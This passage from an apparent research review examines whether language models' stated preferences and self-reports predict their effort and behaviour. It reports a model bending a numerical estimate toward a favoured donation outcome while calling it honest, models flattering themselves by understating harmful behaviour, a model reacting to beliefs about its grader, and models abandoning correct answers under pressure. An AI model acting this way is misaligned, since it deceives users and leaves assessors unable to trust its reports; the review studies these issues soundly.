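Nahum and colleagues' list includes many tasks that a model may be unable or not allowed to complete, like counting to a billion. It has 83 repetitive or exhaustive tasks, 169 that involve physical actions and 70 that a model should refuse for ethical or legal reasons, with some overlap. The researchers also limited answers to 1,000 tokens. Models explained low motivation ratings with words such as "tedious", but also with "illegal" and "capable". The models' separate ratings of their mastery of each task correlated at 0.78 with their motivation ratings. A motivation rating is therefore partly a prediction of whether the model is able or allowed to do the task. Ratings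 given after the task may have matched performance better because the model could then see its own answer.

Nahum and colleagues also ran a test closer to Zhou and Ackerman's, keeping the task the same and adding a message to the prompt. When the message promised $1,000 for one of two tasks, models chose that task 81% of the time, compared with 50% without a message. When it described one task as futile, they chose that task 12.5% of the time. But when the models had no choice of task, the promise raised their motivation ratings without consistently improving their work.

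The discouraging messages described in the previous section did make the work worse. One of them read "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try hard. So in both studies, a direct statement about effort changed the work more reliably than a reward did.

The remaining disagreement is over what to call this. Nahum and colleagues regard motivation as something that links a model's ratings, choices and performance. Zhou and Ackerman argue that the preferences a model reports in a questionnaire are not desires, since they don't drive its behaviour as a person's or an animal's desires would. The tests with a fixed task are more relevant to an assessor who wants to measure effort, and in those tests a higher rating or a more valued outcome did not reliably lead to better work.

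### Advice, refusals and task performance

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found a similar difference between choices and performance. It measured the preferences of five advanced models among 72 entities that could receive donations. Each model compared the entities in pairs and also ranked half of them directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

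In separate conversations, simulated users asked the models which of two entities to support. The models' advice matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused to answer more often when the question involved entities they liked less. The advice results are partly expected, because recommending one of two entities is very similar to saying which one you prefer. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged models to use their own preferences.

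Slama and colleagues then told the models that a user was in a competition and would donate the prize to a particular entity. The models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. For the first two, the correlations between preference and accuracy were 0.55 and 0.64, but the differences in accuracy were small. Both can be true because correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, regardless of the size of the rise. On longer tasks in which models worked as agents, preferences had no significant effect.

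Preferences don't always predict choices either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers in a questionnaire and used them to predict the outcomes of games. The researchers looked only at the final round, when players no longer have to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would get. Errors about the partner's payoff and the effect on the environment depended on the game and the model.

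Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, had more success with a virtual environment of four rooms. Each room contained letters on one theme: topics the model had said it liked, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism. After previewing all the letters, the model could move freely between rooms. Claude models' stated preferences generally matched where they went, but more closely in some models and conditions than in others.

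### When values do affect the work

The best evidence that models' values can affect their effort comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

Their main experiments show that a model's values can change its answers. In one experiment, a user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet: the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side led to the good donation. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started with 54 million spots and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimate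 as honest.

One possible reason the donation mattered here, when the prizes in the writing competition did not, is that the model could determine the result just by changing a number, whereas a better essay would only improve its chance of winning. The money transfer may be similar, because the model's persistence could decide whether the recipient got the money. Nobody has tested this explanation by keeping the model and the outcome the same while varying how directly the model's work leads to that outcome.

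The kind of consequence may also matter. The late checkpoint of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, so training can make a model respond to one kind of consequence even if it doesn't respond to others.

### How the question affects the preference

Forcing a model to choose can make a weak preference look strong. Suppose a model has no real preference between Norway and Finland but always breaks the tie in favour of Norway. Its answers would be consistent, so the gap between the two countries' fitted values could be large.

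In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models directly which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, was more important. They then gave the models dilemmas that required choosing an action, and inferred from those choices which values each model put first. When the direct questions also offered "equal preference" and "depends" as answers, models chose one of these at least 48% of the time, and some always did.

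When models could answer the direct questions neutrally, their remaining answers predicted their choices in the dilemmas much better. In Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the value rankings from the questions and the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the researchers also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below in many models, because there were too few clear choices to compare.

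The same model can therefore seem to act on its values or ignore them, depending on the questionnaire. Some rankings in the writing competition may include such artificial preferences. But these can hardly explain the whole result, since a model that consistently ranks 60 humans above a cockroach probably doesn't value the two equally.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own ranking of values before it faced the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less closely, especially for Claude models.

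### How well models describe their own behaviour

A model whose preferences don't predict its effort might still be able to describe its usual behavior accurately from other evidence. Two studies from September 2026 tested this.

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) recorded 23 aspects of how agents worked on 86 everyday tasks, such as whether they asked the user questions before answering. It then asked 14 models to choose the description that best fitted their typical behaviour. On average, a model's answers matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the aspects, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did little better than chance, at 34.8%.

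A model could beat random guessing by describing assistants in general. If most assistants ask questions before answering, for example, that description would get the item about asking questions right. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) controlled for this in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often 12 models behaved in certain ways in different situations. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, for questions in different academic subjects. They asked each model to predict its own rates, then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and actual rates.

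| Source of the prediction | With only a description of the situation | With the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models' average answer, about themselves | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Seeing the test questions improved predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. The best predictor in the study was the average behaviour of the other models (correlation 0.53), which doesn't require asking the model anything.

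In some tests, models had little to know about themselves that wasn't also true of other models. In tests of academic ability, for example, models mostly found the same subjects hard, so almost all the variation was shared. But models differed greatly in how they followed policies when working as agents, and their self-reports were poor there too. The policy result is harder to interpret because even when a model was shown the test questions, it saw only the start of a long interaction.

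Models also gave flattering reports of themselves. On tests where a high rate was harmful, they predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure in any subject, so its predictions could not show in which subjects it was more likely to do so.

Giving a model a record of its own past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19, but another model given the same record predicted that behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.28. The larger, more advanced models in the study were not detectably better at describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models partly learned to describe how they had behaved before it.

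### When a report is usable evidence

A model's report of what it values is most useful for predicting behavior close to what the question asked about. If a coding agent rates fixing security bugs at 95 and writing documentation at 40, a developer can reasonably expect it to choose to fix a bug when it can do either. The ratings don't show that it would write careless documentation if that were its only task. To find out, the developer has to compare its documentation with the best it can produce, or keep the task the same and vary what depends on the result. A developer who does the latter should also test a plain instruction to work hard, because if even that makes no difference, the test may be unable to detect effort.

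The question should be about a specific behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that many earlier studies used broad personality traits, which only weakly predict specific behaviour even in people. "Would you check every calculation in this spreadsheet?" is therefore a better question than "Are you conscientious?" The model should also be able to answer that it has no preference or that the answer depends on the situation.

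Tagliabue and Dung list three assumptions behind self-reports: that the model can examine its own preferences, that it understands the question, and that it is motivated to answer accurately. An assessor can test all three together by checking whether the model's reports predict its later behaviour. The reports have to predict it better than the model's answers about AI in general do, and better than the behaviour of similar models does. Otherwise, they may be accurate without providing information about that particular model.

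A model's denial of harmful behaviour is particularly weak evidence, since models tend to understate such behaviour and some deny it in every situation. If an assessor can't test the behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking what a capable AI agent would do. This gives predictions at least as accurate as the model's own report, with less bias in the model's favour.
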